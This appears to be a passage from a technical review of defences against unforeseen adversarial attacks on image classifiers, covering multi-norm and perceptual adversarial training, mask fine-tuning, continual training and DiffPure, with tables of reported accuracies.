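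Tramèr and Boneh's most relevant test for unknown attacks mixes two known ones. The attacker uses part of the allowance for each, for example half the rotation and half the ℓ∞ radius. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained on ℓ∞ changes and rotations from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though it had trained on both kinds of change. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, and networks are often close to linear near a given picture. No such result holds for mixtures with rotations.

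### One attack that combines three norms

The worst-case strategy runs each attack separately and compares only the finished pictures. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead compare the norms at every step of a single attack. Starting from the current picture, their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
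2. Make one candidate for each norm. The ℓ∞ candidate moves every value equally far, the ℓ2 candidate follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 candidate changes only the few values with the largest gradients.
3. Bring each candidate back within the limit for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and repeat.

The change can therefore start out spread over the picture and end up concentrated in a few values, or the reverse, which is not possible when the attacks are run separately.

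Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞ (just under 8/255), 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in all three norms.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
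| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Joint attack | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, training on the joint attack lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 2.7 points, but triples accuracy against all the attacks together. Almost every picture classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack is also classified correctly under attacks in the other two norms. This agrees with Tramèr and Boneh, who observed that their networks tended to be robust to all the attacks on a picture or to none.

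These figures come from 1,000 images and from attacks older than AutoAttack, so the true accuracies may be lower. The choice of attack can greatly affect the result. The ℓ1-trained network resisted gradient-based ℓ1 attacks reasonably well, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 7.9%.

The same problem can mislead training. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three norms learned filters that respond only when a value rises above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a black pixel (value 0) can rise to 0.3 without effect, which stops the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ1 attacker could raise the pixel to 0.8 and activate the filter, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so a gradient-based attack never finds this change. The network therefore appears to resist ℓ1 attacks during training. When Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, the network's accuracy was only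 52%.

Maini and colleagues' joint attack produced fewer of these filters. On MNIST, it gave 58.4% accuracy against all attacks, compared with 42.1% for the worst-case strategy and 34.9% for the average one. On CIFAR-10, the average strategy did better than the worst-case one, so a developer can't assume that either will work better on a new dataset. The worst-case strategy was also hard to tune, exceeding 40% in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried.

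The joint attack also saves computation. With two attack steps, Singh and colleagues' ImageNet recipe needs three gradient passes per update. The worst-case strategy with three norms would need at least seven, which would increase the computation for training their ConvNeXt-B from the equivalent of 750 ordinary epochs to 1,750. Because the joint attack uses one gradient for all three candidates, it would still need only three gradient passes, plus some faster forward passes to compare the candidates. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes another way to save computation, stochastic adversarial training, which picks one norm at random each time instead of running all three attacks.

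### Perceptual adversarial training

A list of norms still omits warps, tints and anything else the developer didn't think of. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list with one broad limit in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their method, perceptual adversarial training, keeps the min-max objective but lets the attacker make any change whose LPIPS distance from the original is small enough. The attacker can therefore change pixel values a lot, as a slight warp does at a sharp edge, if the features that LPIPS compares stay similar.

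Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that this set closely approximates all the changes that people can't notice, and that training on it protects against kinds of attack not used in training. If LPIPS matched human perception perfectly and training found the worst changes, this protection would extend to any invisible attack. In their review of earlier work, however, Hou and Liu group perceptual training with multi-norm training and judge that the gains of all such methods across different threats remain limited.

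Even with a perfect perceptual distance, training against invisible changes would not ensure robustness to fog, snow and most text-steered edits, which are easy to see. Raising the LPIPS limit would bring more visible changes into training, but it would also add pictures that no longer match their labels. Training on those pictures with their old labels would teach the classifier to confuse classes and lower its clean accuracy.

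The amount of computation is another obstacle on ImageNet. Each attack step has to compute gradients through both the classifier and the network that measures distance, and keeping a picture within an LPIPS limit is harder than clipping its colour values. Using a small distance network such as AlexNet would keep the extra gradient computation modest.

ℓ∞ training certainly leaves much of this set uncovered, since LPA, the attack limited only by LPIPS, fooled the robust Swin-L on nearly every picture. However, the adversarially trained models in Liu, Wei and colleagues' main comparison had all trained on ordinary pixel attacks, so it can't show whether perceptual training would have helped against their prompt-based attack.

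### Training on edits

Developers can also train classifiers on meaningful changes to an image. Zimmerli describes an early attack that can reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10% by shifting an image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness. In 2023, Hsiung and colleagues extended adversarial training to combinations of such changes, including hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. An attacker limited to these operations has only a few settings to adjust, such as an angle or a colour shift, so the search is much smaller than one over 150,528 colour values. But the developer still has to list the operations in advance.

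A generative model could supply a much wider range of changes. The attack would adjust the compressed version of the picture that the generator works from, instead of adding δ to the pixels, and the classifier would train on the results. This is difficult because it takes so much computation. Instruct2Attack's editing model makes three predictions at each of 20 steps, or 60 per picture. An attack with two search steps per training picture would need 120 predictions, and one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures would need about 144 million. The attack would also have to compute gradients back through all these predictions.

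Taking a few large steps, as Hu and colleagues do, would make this require less computation. The classifier might still learn to resist patterns peculiar to one generator rather than the edits themselves. A fair test would therefore attack it using an editing model that was not used in training.

### Fine-tuning on geometric masks

Zimmerli's study includes a small, direct test of whether robustness to one visible change carries over to another. The attack lays a semi-transparent pattern of polygons over the whole picture. At an opacity of 64 out of 255, a pattern of triangles, four to a row, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 33.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly. At an opacity of 128, it fooled the model on 92.2%.

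Zimmerli fine-tuned three copies of the network for three epochs, with a mask at opacity 64 on half of the training pictures. The masks were the triangles in one colour scheme for the first copy, the triangles in two colour schemes for the second, and randomly chosen shapes in both schemes for the third. The three copies had clean accuracy of 75% to 77% on ImageNet, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the study.

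The protection carried over well to new shapes. In a colour scheme used to fine-tune all three copies, masks with 5-sided polygons fooled the ordinary network on 38.7% of pictures and masks with 20-sided polygons on 46.8%, but both fooled each fine-tuned copy on less than 16%. Doubling the opacity made little difference to the copy trained only on triangles. Rotating the mask by 45 degrees also had little effect, but this is weaker evidence of protection because the rotated mask was also the least damaging to the ordinary network.

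A separate test compared this copy with six people on ten easily distinguished classes. The mask was a denser pattern of hexagons, so its shape was new to the network. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Opacity of the mask | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned on triangles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90 | 99.85 | 100.00 |
| 64 | 89.32 | 99.13 | 97.33 |
| 96 | 52.05 | 97.43 | 96.00 |
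| 128 | 26.17 | 87.16 | 93.33 |

People could still recognise nearly all the masked pictures, so the original labels still applied. Fine-tuning on a different, fainter pattern closed most of the gap between the network and people.

New colours were much harder to defend against. The copy trained on one colour scheme became more vulnerable when the masks used another. Training on two schemes helped with both, but all three copies did worse on a third scheme that none had been trained on. When the shapes, their number and their colours were all new, the copy trained on random masks did best, by a margin of 18%.

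A network may find it easy to learn to ignore a particular set of colours wherever they appear, which would explain why the shape mattered so little. The experiment shows that robustness can carry over well when one feature of an attack changes but poorly when another does, even if a person would see the two attacks as closely related.

The masks were also fixed patterns whose shape and colour were not optimised to fool a particular network. The fine-tuned copies might do much worse against an attacker who optimised the masks. In Instruct2Attack's control experiment, for instance, adding snow hardly affected undefended networks until a search adjusted the edit to fool them.

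### Adding new attacks as they appear

If a network must be trained explicitly on colours, its developer can add each new scheme to the training once someone uses it. Continual robust training applies this idea to attacks in general. The developer updates an existing robust network when a new attack becomes known, rather than trying to predict every attack.

Such updates need to take little compute. Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) briefly fine-tunes an already robust classifier for one or several norms. This avoids repeating the long first stage of training, which takes most of the compute on ImageNet.

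Updating a network to resist a new attack must not undo its earlier protection. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, so a long update on rotations alone could plausibly erase ℓ∞ robustness. Keeping the old attacks in the training mixture reduces this risk, but the number of old attacks grows with each update. Hou and Liu argue that trade-offs between different attacks then leave the network less robust to some of them.

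A model that relies on updates also remains vulnerable to a new attack until the update arrives. That may be acceptable for a spam filter that its operator can replace within days, but much less so for a classifier built into a device that rarely receives updates. The underlying problem, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, is that a model trained on any chosen set of attacks may face others once deployed.

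### Cleaning the picture with DiffPure

DiffPure is a defence that does not depend on knowing the attack in advance. It adds random noise to each picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. The noise should drown out small adversarial changes, and the diffusion model should not restore them, because it has learned what ordinary pictures look like.

Liu, Wei and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarial training on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows Swin-L's accuracy, in per cent, under attacks that were not designed to account for DiffPure.

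| Attack | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.92 | 81.40 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 59.56 | 81.02 |
| Fog | 60.82 | 73.56 |
| Snow | 62.34 | 75.9 |
| StAdv (warping) | 51.62 | 74.48 |
| Instruct2Attack | 4.98 | 55.18 |

DiffPure seems better in every row, but the comparison is unfair. The attacks on the adversarially trained network used that network's own gradients, while those on DiffPure were aimed at a classifier without the cleaning step, and so not at the full defence. DiffPure also loses less accuracy on unaltered pictures. An undefended Swin-L scores 85.06% on these, and DiffPure loses 3.7 points compared with 6.1 for adversarial training.

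Liu, Wei and colleagues therefore also ran adaptive attacks on DiffPure. DiffPure draws new noise each time, which makes the gradient from a single run unreliable, so the attacks average over several runs and use BPDA to approximate the gradients. These attacks need so much computation that the test covered only 200 pictures and, for Instruct2Attack, only the instruction "make it in snow". Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first when the attacker ignores DiffPure and then when the attacker accounts for it.

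| Classifier behind DiffPure | No attack | PGD | StAdv | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 68.5 → 44.0 | 57.0 → 34.0 | 43.5 → 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 75.0 → 56.0 | 59.0 → 40.5 | 52.5 → 9.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.0 | 75.5 → 68.5 | 69.0 → 52.5 | 52.0 → 20.5 |

Instruct2Attack lowers Swin-B's accuracy to 52.0% when the attack does not account for the defence's cleaning step, and to 20.5% when it does. The lower figure is the better measure of robustness, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and the stronger attack gives a tighter one. An attacker with full access would also have no reason to ignore the cleaning step. With 200 pictures, the margin of error on 20.5% is about ±6 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference between the two figures.

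The like-for-like drop from adapting the attack is 31.5 points. The difference between 55.18% and 20.5% does not measure this effect, because the 55.18% result is for a different network, Swin-L, and used more pictures and five instructions.

DiffPure still defends better against small pixel changes than against edits. Liu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to their edited pictures looking natural, which makes the diffusion model less likely to remove the changes. This fits the Swin-B results, where accuracy was 68.5% even under an adaptive PGD attack.

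DiffPure may also protect against Instruct2Attack better than ℓ∞ training does. The adversarially trained Swin-B scored 3.47%, about 17 points less than the ordinary Swin-B protected by DiffPure, but the two were tested on different pictures, and the 3.47% is an average over five instructions. The choice of instruction is unlikely to explain the gap, since the robust Swin-L scored only about a point higher with the snow instruction than on average.

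Weaker attacks could explain part of this result, because random noise and approximate gradients make DiffPure hard to attack well. Its true robust accuracy may be considerably below 20.5%. DiffPure also runs a diffusion model on every picture it classifies, whereas adversarial training adds no computation once the network is trained.

Liu, Wei and colleagues tested DiffPure and adversarial training separately. Putting DiffPure in front of the robust Swin-B and repeating the adaptive attack would show whether the two defences together protect better than either one alone.
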